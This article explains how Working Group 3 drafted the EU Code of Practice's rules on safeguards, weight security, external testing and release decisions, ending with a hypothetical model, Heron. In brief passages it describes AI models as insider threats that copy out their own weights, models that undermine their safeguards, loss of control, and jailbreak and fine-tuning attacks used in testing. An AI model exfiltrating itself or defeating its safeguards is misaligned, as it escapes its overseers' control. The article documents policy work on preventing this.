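# Working Group 3 of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: drafting the rules on technical risk mitigation

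## The working group, its chairs and its legal task

Working Group 3 was one of four groups that drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI ("the Code") between October 2024 and July 2025. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Working Group 3 dealt with technical risk mitigation, which covered the safeguards developers put on their most capable models, the protection of those models against theft, and the decision whether to go ahead with a model at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it spells out come from the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign.

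### Articles 51, 55 and 56

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. They apply to providers, the companies or bodies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. Article 53 gives every provider duties on documentation and copyright, and Article 55 adds further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the notice that opened the drafting to applicants, lists these further duties. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. They must also give the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Code was meant to specify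 how much protection is adequate and which safeguards count as mitigation.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because computing power is easier to measure than capability, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in total. A provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on factors such as the size of its training data, its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

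In December 2024 the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs of the four groups assumed that this test would cover only a small number of models and providers. They wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) that later drafts might have to change significantly if they were wrong. By July 2025 the chairs responsible for systemic risk were warning that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, in a statement that one of them put online (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

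Under Article 56, the AI Office, the European Commission department that now enforces these rules, must encourage and facilitate a code of practice. A provider that signs the code can use it to show compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same obligations and must show compliance another way, as Chatham House explained in *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

Signing the Code does not make a provider safe from enforcement. The preamble to *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) stated that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, and that wording stayed through every draft into the final text. A European harmonised standard would go further and give providers a legal presumption of conformity, and the drafters described the Code as a bridge until such a standard exists.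 The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, were to judge whether the finished Code was adequate. If it was not, the Commission could write common rules itself, so providers who disliked a draft had some reason to stay and argue over it.

### Four groups and thirteen drafters

The AI Office divided the work roughly as the Act does. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, which concern all providers. The other three groups divided the obligations in Article 55. Working Group 2 covered risk identification and assessment, including model evaluation; Working Group 3 covered technical risk mitigation; and Working Group 4 covered internal governance, including incident reports. The Office's call explicitly included cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure in Working Group 3's brief.

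Anyone whom the AI Office admitted to the plenary, the full body of participants, could join as many working groups as they liked, and all meetings took place online. Companies, trade associations and civil society organisations needed a presence or planned operations in the EU, but academics did not. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the texts and the participants commented on them, so Working Group 3's drafts were mainly the work of three people.

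The AI Office chose the group leaders from academics and independent experts who volunteered. It asked for expertise in the subject, the ability to run a large consultation, and independence. Candidates were to have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, and to declare any interests they did have. The posts were unpaid and required weekly work, with some intensive periods. The Commission added geographic diversity and gender balance to the criteria when it presented its choices on 30 September 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*, three members of the European Parliament had already questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

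IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's biographies of the chair and vice-chairs. The chair, Bengio, is a Canadian professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Vice-chair Privitera, who is Italian and German, founded and runs the KIRA Center, an independent AI policy non-profit in Berlin. Rajkumar, the other vice-chair, is Canadian and was a doctoral candidate in AI at the University of Cambridge when the AI Office appointed him. He had earlier been a researcher at Mila and then an adviser to the British science secretary. While an adviser, he co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

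### Bengio's statements and the International AI Safety Report

The independence rule did not exclude people with firm views on AI risk, such as Bengio. In a talk on 8 February 2025, between the second and third drafts, he called the loss of human control over AI "the elephant in the room". He argued that a company should protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from thieves and also from the model itself, which could be an insider threat and might copy its weights elsewhere. Bengio (2025), in *EU CoP's Security Focus*, also gave a rare account of one drafting choice. His group had asked developers to meet Security Level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, whose top level is 5, and had received "some pushback". He defended Level 3 as a compromise for now, because Levels 4 and 5 would need new research that he thought governments should fund. He was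 also concerned about controls on data centres and computing power, but these were outside the Code's scope.

Bengio said in that talk that evaluation had made a lot of progress, but that there was no very good answer yet for what to do once a system turns out to have dangerous capabilities. Working Group 3, which he chaired, had to write commitments on safeguards even though he thought the science behind them was incomplete. If he was right, the group could rely less on existing practice than Working Group 2 could.

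A week later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models* that Bengio expected heavy pressure as the text neared its final form, with political forces pushing "to dilute or even eliminate the AI Act". Bengio rejected some of the criticism of the draft and said the Code should create a level playing field among providers and encourage innovation in safety. On 10 July 2025, the day the Code was published, Bengio (2025) wrote on Bluesky that he had co-written the Safety and Security Chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk. He called it "lean but effective" and said he was proud of it.

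Over the same months, Bengio and Privitera were also working on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how to manage them. The report was backed by 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Bengio chaired it, and Privitera was lead writer of the 2025 edition (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in January 2025. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of Working Group 1, was also in the report's writing group, and Nuria Oliver, the transparency co-chair, sat on its international advisory panel. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published an update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, with Privitera again a co-author. It covered technical safeguards and risk management, nearly the same subject as Working Group 3's.

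Both documents draw on some of the same science. When the report came out, Bengio wrote that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, help transparency and research but can also enable misuse that developers find difficult or impossible to monitor or mitigate. The chairs had included the same difficulty in their drafting principles a month earlier. They wrote in the second draft that commitments might need adapting because a provider that releases its weights freely has different tools for limiting risk. The same few experts were summarising the evidence for governments and turning it into commitments for companies. This does not prove that one document influenced the other, since the chairs cited a wide literature and took comments from hundreds of people.

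### One drafting round

A public consultation in the summer of 2024 drew 427 submissions, and the chairs based the first draft on them. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September. Each round after that followed much the same course. The second round is the easiest to trace because the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists its dates.

The AI Office published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and opened a written survey the same day, with answers due by 15 January. Participants could also comment orally at the working group meetings in the week of 13 January. The following week, the chairs held workshops with providers and met a subgroup of the AI Board. A plenary on 27 January summed up the round. The chairs then had about six weeks to revise the draft before the third came out on 11 March.

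The first draft drew 354 survey responses. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reported 336 for the second. Each figure is roughly one response for every three participants, but neither shows how much weight any response carried. The chairs had to synthesise the responses and held no votes. In the second draft, they also warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, because they might not have got to them yet.

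The AI Office and the chairs had separate jobs throughout. The AI Office set up the groups, checked who could take part, appointed the chairs, organised the meetings and gave legal advice. The chairs moderated the discussions, decided what to do with the comments, and signed each draft as "a group of independent Chairs and Vice-Chairs". The separation was not complete, because the department that supported the drafting would later help judge whether the Code was adequate and then enforce the Act.

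### The dispute over access

Unlike other participants, providers had their own workshops with the chairs in addition to the ordinary meetings. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before the first draft was public, and the Commission's timetable lists a fourth for the week of 24 March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, objected in an investigation published on 30 April 2025, which drew on interviews and lobby papers. They argued that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process and had used them to weaken the rules on advanced AI, as Euronews (2025) reported. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quoted a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

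The charge grew sharper towards the end of the process. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies privileged access in the final stage. In July a cross-party group of lawmakers complained that providers had seen the final text when Parliament had not. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* names Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara and Axel Voss among the lawmakers. Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the Act, also said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

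The Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained that providers could discuss the code's content in separate workshops because they are the main addressees of a code under Article 56. The Commission promised minutes of these discussions to all plenary participants. In March 2025, its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) added that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for downstream industry, the companies that build on other firms' models.

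This is a fair case for consulting providers, who alone know in detail what a given safeguard would cost them. It also amounts to an admission that providers had more contact with the drafters, as the campaigners said. It is harder to establish whether that contact changed the text, because companies also sent written comments and lobbied the Commission directly, and any of these could have led to a change in their favour. The minutes of earlier workshops do not show who saw the last version first, which was the subject of the July complaint.

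### Who wrote which clause

Working Group 3's subject is fairly easy to find in the first two drafts, since both have a part headed "technical risk mitigation". In the first draft, this part contains three measures, which cover mitigations, safety and security reports, and decisions about development and deployment. The second draft moves the reports to a general part at the front and turns the rest into separate commitments on safety mitigations, security mitigations, and development and deployment decisions. The heading is a less reliable guide to who wrote the text than to its subject, because all thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed the whole document and described the groups as working in close collaboration.

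The third draft combined the work of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 in a single safety and security section, and the final chapter kept that arrangement. The chapter's title page (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) lists the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups together and doesn't credit any clause to any of them. Two of the chapter's commitments, "Safety mitigations" and "Security mitigations", keep their titles from the second draft, and Bengio confirms in his talk that his group handled security, so there is strong evidence that these two came from Working Group 3. The evidence is weaker for the decision whether to proceed with a model, because the final chapter ties that decision to the test of whether a risk is acceptable, and Working Group 2 handled risk assessment.

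## How the mitigation text changed from the first draft to the last

Working Group 3's clauses went through four versions in eight months. The AI Office published the first on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS. The second followed in December, the third in March 2025 and the final text in July. In the second draft, the chairs added boxes explaining what they had changed and what respondents had asked for. They left such boxes out of the final chapter, so the reasons for the last changes are much harder to establish than those for the first.

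### Safeguards on the model

Measure 12 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked each signatory to set out which safeguards it would apply at each level of danger in its Framework, the standing document on how it manages risk. The chairs described this logic as "if-then", meaning that if a model turns out to have capability X, mitigations Y must be in place. At a minimum, the safeguards had to keep risk below the level the signatory considered intolerable. The signatory also had to acknowledge where no adequate safeguard existed yet.

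Some respondents wanted more detail on which safeguards the Code required. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs responded with a list of measures, but signatories were only "encouraged to consider" them. The list included filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The most ambitious item was a quantitative guarantee about the model's behavior.

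The drafters said they had not made the list compulsory because technical risk mitigation was a developing field with few solutions known to work, and a fixed set might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". They preferred to commit signatories to reducing risk to an acceptable level with state-of-the-art measures. For the most dangerous tiers, a signatory would have to explain why it expected its safeguards to be enough, with a margin of safety.

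This approach suits a field in which researchers keep breaking existing defences. It also lets two companies meet the same commitment with very different safeguards, and much depends on what each calls acceptable. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomed safety rules that focus on results and let providers choose the methods.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) kept the list, still as a set of examples. The chairs added newer techniques, such as defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards. They also wrote that safeguards must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, for instance when users try to talk a model out of its refusals.

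### RAND SL3 and the security goal

The first draft did not set a specific security level. Instead, the chairs asked in a list of open questions which cybersecurity standards should apply to these models. Respondents wanted something more concrete, and in December the chairs proposed RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3).

RAND's levels describe how capable an attacker the defences should be able to stop. The second draft described SL3 as thwarting theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats". This would include a criminal group or an employee with access to the weights. The chairs encouraged but did not require signatories to work towards SL4 or above, and only if they expected state-level attackers.

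The draft also listed the measures this would involve. Signatories would keep a register of every device that stored model weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit how many people had direct access to them. They would check the backgrounds of staff with access and limit the rate at which an interface could send out data, so that nobody could secretly copy the weights through it. Accredited outsiders would review their security frequently. The chairs wrote that they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

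The chairs met some "pushback", as Bengio remarked in February 2025. SL3 nevertheless stayed in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March, which committed signatories to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The words "or equivalent" gave signatories some flexibility, but the chairs made the commitment stricter in other ways. It now included achieving higher security levels under conditions specified in the detailed measures, and it counted AI systems among the possible insiders.

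SL3 disappeared from the text between 11 March and 10 July 2025. Under the final *Safety and Security Chapter*, each signatory defines its own "Security Goal", in which it specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. These are much the same types of attacker as in SL3, but there is no longer an external benchmark for how capable they might be. An appendix retains many of the specific protections from the second draft, including encryption, so less was lost than the removal of SL3 suggests.

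Protection for unreleased algorithmic insights, the methods a company has discovered for training better models, disappeared in the same months. The first draft covered them in general terms, as information "necessary to train or use" an unreleased model, and the next two drafts named them, but the final security commitment covers only the model and its parameters. This is a substantial gap, because a thief with the methods and enough computing power can train new models instead of having only the one that stolen weights provide.

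There is little evidence that company lobbying caused either change. Bengio did not say who had pushed back. Two industry papers on the third draft discuss the safety commitments at length, but neither contains a request to remove SL3 or algorithmic insights. One is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which Microsoft sent to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to its entry in Germany's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The other is *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from eco, an association of about 1,000 internet companies. Other companies may have asked for the changes in private, or the chairs may have decided that a legal text should not depend on one research organisation's scale.

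### Reports, indicators and fewer commitments

Measure 13 of the first draft created the safety and security report, which later became the Model Report. The report was to set out a model's risks before and after mitigation and form the basis of any decision about developing or releasing the model. One clause required the report sent to the AI Office to be the same one the company used internally.

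That clause lasted five weeks. Some respondents called it onerous and warned that it would damage internal decision-making. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the example that legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks at all. The chairs dropped the clause and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead. The worry is realistic, since lawyers do discourage employees from writing down things a regulator may read. But the AI Office lost a simple check on whether it was seeing what the company's executives had seen.

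The second draft introduced performance indicators, most of them target percentages. For example, signatories would protect 100% of the copies of their unreleased weights, and 80% of the evaluations they used for the highest risk tier would be state-of-the-art. The chairs removed all the indicators in March and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, singled this out as a major change.

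It mattered less for Working Group 3, whose part of the second draft had only two indicators, both on security, and none on safety mitigations or the decision to proceed. A related indicator in the Framework commitment shows how weak such measures could be. It counted the share of risk tiers for which a signatory had either described mitigations or stated that none existed yet, so a company with no safeguards could have scored 100%.

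The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 commitments on safety and security, with the detailed measures in a separate document. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve digital industry associations called this version "encouraging - but still insufficient" and its reporting duties too cumbersome. Microsoft objected particularly to Measure II.9.2, which would require a provider to submit forecasts of a model's capabilities, its possible risks and the planned mitigations four weeks after first notifying the AI Office of the model. Training would often still be under way by then, and Microsoft argued that the result would be a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". eco made a similar complaint.

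The final chapter has ten commitments, and adequacy assessments no longer have one of their own. This change, at least, went in the same direction as a documented request. Microsoft had also suggested merging the commitments on safety and security mitigations into those on risk assessment, but the chairs kept them separate. On the day of publication, Bitkom (2025) said that the Code was simpler and closer to the Act than the early drafts, but that its testing duties were still extensive and vague.

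### The decision to proceed

Measure 14 of the first draft would have had signatories state in advance when inadequate safeguards would lead them to stop developing a model, withdraw it or delete it. They would also state how they could resume, such as through better mitigations or "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". A company could therefore, in principle, have released a model it considered too dangerous by arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks.

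The chairs made the clause stricter in the second draft by removing the cost-benefit route. A signatory that had stopped would now need to show that risk was below the unacceptable level before continuing. The chairs still encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits, but no longer as an alternative to reducing the risk. They did not explain this change, although it was probably the most important one in the clause.

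They did explain two other changes, both made in response to feedback. First, they added staged deployment, in which a provider starts with a small group of vetted users, watches for problems and widens access gradually. A company that plans to publish its weights might begin with a closed release, because it can't take the weights back once they are public.

The second concerned outside authorisation. Under the first draft, signatories would say when their decisions would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. This required only a description, but it could be read as a first step towards a licensing system. In December the chairs clarified that signatories did not have to involve outsiders, only to disclose whether they did. They pointed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary company pledges that already included the same requirement.

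By the third draft, the decision on whether to proceed was part of a commitment on whether a risk is acceptable, and signatories were to use that test "to inform the decision". The final wording is firmer because a signatory will proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The signatory still writes and applies the criteria, but this clause shows that the text did not simply get weaker with each draft.

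### Whether outsiders must test a model before release

The most persistent argument over the safety rules was about testing by independent experts. The clauses on this testing began in Working Group 4's part of the Code, on governance, but they bear directly on Working Group 3's work on risk mitigation because outside testers can find out whether a safeguard works.

Under Measure 17 of the first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or other third parties. The chairs said the testing was meant to make the assessment of risks and mitigations more accurate and to give assurance to people outside the company. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out at the time that the AI Act itself did not provide for such audits.

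According to the chairs in the second draft, providers objected that there were still few qualified assessors and that strict requirements would be burdensome and sometimes unnecessary. They also feared that testing would become a de facto approval process. Other respondents wanted stricter rules than the first draft's. The chairs tried to satisfy both sides by requiring outside assessors only in particular cases. A provider would need them for a given risk unless it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors, provided it recorded the disagreement in the Model Report.

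The chairs reversed this in March, when the third draft made outside assessment before release the default "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Both eco and Microsoft replied that this went beyond the Act. They cited Recital 114, a passage in the Act's introductory text that mentions internal or external testing "as appropriate", which they took to mean that a provider may choose between the two. The chairs had already read it differently in December, saying that the Code could specify when external testing is appropriate. The recital's wording could not settle the matter, because both readings are possible and a recital does not create obligations of its own.

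Microsoft and eco also raised practical objections. eco was concerned that giving testers deep access would expose trade secrets and make models less secure, and said that providers have the expertise to test their own models and an interest in reducing the risks. Microsoft argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that evaluation science was immature and that there were no good criteria yet for judging outside testers. It wanted the Code never to require external assessment, only to encourage it when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available.

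Safety advocates argued for an obligation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, lobbied for compulsory testing by qualified and independent third parties, according to its entry in Germany's register of lobbyists. Independent testing addresses the weakest point in eco's argument. A company does have an interest in avoiding disaster, but it also has an interest in releasing its model before a competitor does, and its evaluators work under the same management as the people who want to launch.

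Expert opinion gave the advocates some support. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 possible measures. The specialists worked in AI safety and in fields such as critical infrastructure, weapons risks and discrimination. Third-party audits before deployment were one of three measures that stood out, each with more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk covered. The other two were risk assessment before deployment and incident reporting combined with security information sharing. However, the survey measures what experts believe would work, not whether audits have reduced harm. Risto Uuk, the lead author, also worked for the Future of Life Institute.

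The final *Safety and Security Chapter* still requires signatories to appoint independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is when a signatory's model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been assessed. The second is when the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any, in which case it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

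Companies therefore did not get the voluntary rule that Microsoft and eco had asked for. The second exception addresses the complaint about scarce assessors, although the chairs had offered much the same exception in December. It could apply widely if few evaluators qualify, and it gives providers little reason to help more of them qualify.

### Which risks every signatory must address

The list of compulsory risks decides how far Working Group 3's commitments reach, because a signatory only has to mitigate the systemic risks it identifies. The first draft had six:

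- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- the automated use of models for AI research and development
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

In the second draft, the chairs merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks. They also published the considerations they used to select risks. For instance, a risk should be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and developers should be able to assess it in the model itself, before anyone builds a product on it. Signatories would have to consider a further group of risks, including privacy infringements, surveillance and child sexual abuse material.

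The third draft removed large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list of risks and made the wider risks to fundamental rights optional. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, either for their political groups or for Parliament as a whole, objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They were alarmed that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that took part in the other three working groups, told the AI Office that the draft had moved away from protecting fundamental rights, by the group's own account.

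Industry wanted the list shorter still. Microsoft asked the chairs to remove harmful manipulation, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on how someone builds and deploys a product, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. eco thought the definition was too broad and preferred to address manipulation in finished systems where possible. By contrast, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to their own safety standards because so many vehicles depend on them.

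The chairs' considerations from December are the closest thing to a reply to the lawmakers. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, but less capable systems can also discriminate. The second draft traced discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, but tied manipulation to high-impact capabilities. On that reading, discrimination is serious but belongs under other rules. The lawmakers could answer that the same definition includes fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk may harm, and that a biased model used by thousands of companies spreads its bias to all of them.

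The chairs settled on four compulsory risks in the final text: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. They did not grant Microsoft's request or restore discrimination to the list. The *Safety and Security Chapter* still goes some way towards the lawmakers' position, because it requires signatories to look for other systemic risks in five areas, including fundamental rights. A signatory can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights, and the Code then requires no mitigation in that area, but it cannot do the same for the four compulsory risks.

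## What the final safety and security commitments require

After a signatory identifies a model's systemic risks, it must analyse each one, decide whether the risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it is not. The safety and security chapter sets out these steps in detail but lets companies choose most of the risk limits. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

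A hypothetical example can illustrate the difference. A company called Tarn is about to finish Heron, a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The numbers are also invented, but the duties come from the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site reproduces.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Commitment 4 first requires signatories to define risk tiers for each compulsory risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, signatories may use different criteria if tiers do not suit the risk, but they must use tiers for cyber offence.

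The company explains in its Framework how it will use the tiers, why this will keep risks acceptable and which safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, published a sample Framework based mainly on the chapter, with example wording and placeholders for companies to fill in (METR, 2025).

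Tarn has three tiers for cyber offence. A model in tier 1 can explain known software flaws, and one in tier 2 can find new flaws in small programs. A model reaches tier 3 if it can break into a simulated company network from start to finish, without human help, in at least 20% of attempts. Tarn's earlier models reached tier 2, so the Code required Tarn to define a measurable tier above that. Tarn itself chose the simulated network test and the 20% threshold.

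In testing, Heron succeeds in 14% of attempts, which is below the pass mark for tier 3. But Commitment 4 also requires a safety margin, which must allow for the chance that the model will improve after the tests, that the testers missed some of its ability, or that safeguards will fail. Tarn's Framework treats a tier as reached at half the pass mark, which puts Heron in tier 3. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify a size. A rival that set its margin at a quarter of the pass mark would have put the same model in tier 2.

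Whether reaching a tier stops a release depends on the Framework. Under Tarn's, a tier 3 model's risk is unacceptable until safeguards block nearly all misuse. Heron has no safeguards yet, so Tarn may not proceed. This rule covers developing a model, using it and putting it on the market. Tarn must hold back or restrict the release, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. If Heron were already on the market, Tarn would have to withdraw or recall it where necessary. The same duties apply when a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

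### Safeguards and how to test them

Commitment 5 requires appropriate safety mitigations throughout a model's life. The chapter lists eight kinds of example, several of them carried over from the second draft:

- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests
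- staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users
- giving other companies tools to reduce the risk themselves
- techniques that offer quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- tools for safer interaction among AI agents, such as model identifiers and incident monitoring
- newer methods, such as making a model's written reasoning easier to inspect

None of these is compulsory. Tarn trains Heron to refuse hacking requests, adds a filter, and plans to offer the model only to vetted security firms. It must then test whether these safeguards work, and the rules for this are much more specific. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in Tarn's risk scenarios. They must also try to defeat the safeguards, for example by jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around refusals) or fine-tuning (training the model further to change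 its behaviour). They need access to the version of Heron with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also take part, subject to the exceptions for comparable models and failed searches.

Suppose testers get past Heron's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. Tarn's Framework allows no more than five, so the release has to wait. Tarn improves the filter, and in the next round the testers succeed only three times. Tarn decides that the risk is now acceptable and releases Heron to the security firms. If the testers had exceeded the limit again, Tarn would have had to keep withholding the model.

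Tarn set the limit of five itself and could have tried to raise it to 35 after the first round. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but Tarn would have had to justify the new limit, record in a changelog how and why it had changed the Framework, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days.

### Protecting the weights

Under Commitment 6, Tarn must name the attackers its security should stop. Every signatory must include the outside attackers defined in the chapter's glossary, who are comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This definition sets a minimum for every signatory's Security Goal, even though the chairs removed SL3. The Model Report must also explain how far a company's security matches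 relevant standards or guidance, and the chapter still gives RAND's report on securing model weights as an example.

The final code, like the third draft, counts AI models as possible insider threats. Signatories need to plan for state hackers only if they expect to be targeted by them, given what the signatories' models can do. A company with one of the world's best hacking models would find it hard to argue that no government would try to steal it.

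Appendix 4 divides the required protections into five groups:

- **General security**, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates.
- **Unreleased weights**, with at least 256-bit encryption and restricted physical access to data centres.
- **Interfaces to the weights**, including a check at least every six months on which people and programs have access.
- **Insider threats**, including isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out, and checks for tampering with training data.
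- **Assurance**, including simulated attacks and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

Each protection consists of an objective and a method. A company may use a different method if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in the Model Report. For example, Tarn could store its encryption keys in secure hardware other than the chip the appendix specifies. Tarn may also phase in the protections as the model becomes more capable.

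This leaves much less freedom than the list of safety mitigations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in companies' own policies. The highest score for security measures was 74%, but no company scored above 40% for safeguards against misuse. The paper suggested that security teams can draw on established practice, while AI safeguards have no equivalent precedents.

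### Open-weight models and small companies

The security duties end once a model's weights are public, because they can no longer be stolen. The chapter also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense if a thief could download the better model instead, but the chapter gives no method for comparing the two. A model that is weaker overall might still be stronger in a dangerous field such as biology. The exemption covers only security, so the provider still has to assess the model and limit its risks.

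Safety mitigations must take the release strategy into account. If Tarn published Heron's weights, anyone could run the model without the filter and fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and Tarn could not vet users. Tarn would have to build safeguards into the model that survive fine-tuning, perhaps by removing hacking material from the training data, or keep the weights private at first. The Code does not forbid the open release of powerful models, but their providers must show that the risk is acceptable even though several of the usual mitigations are unavailable.

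Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may put less detail in their Model Reports and use simpler oversight arrangements. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The rules on acceptable risk and mitigation still apply to them.

### The Model Report and incident deadlines

Tarn has to justify its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report by the time it puts Heron on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin Tarn used and what would make the justification fail. Tarn might say, for example, that its justification would fail if somebody published a reliable way around the filter. The report must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, describe the safeguards' limitations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check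 some of the evidence.

Under the chapter, a company can release a model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

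Tarn must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. Companies must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If new tools would materially change what Heron can do, Tarn must reassess the risks and finish updating the report before releasing the change.

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to.

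| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

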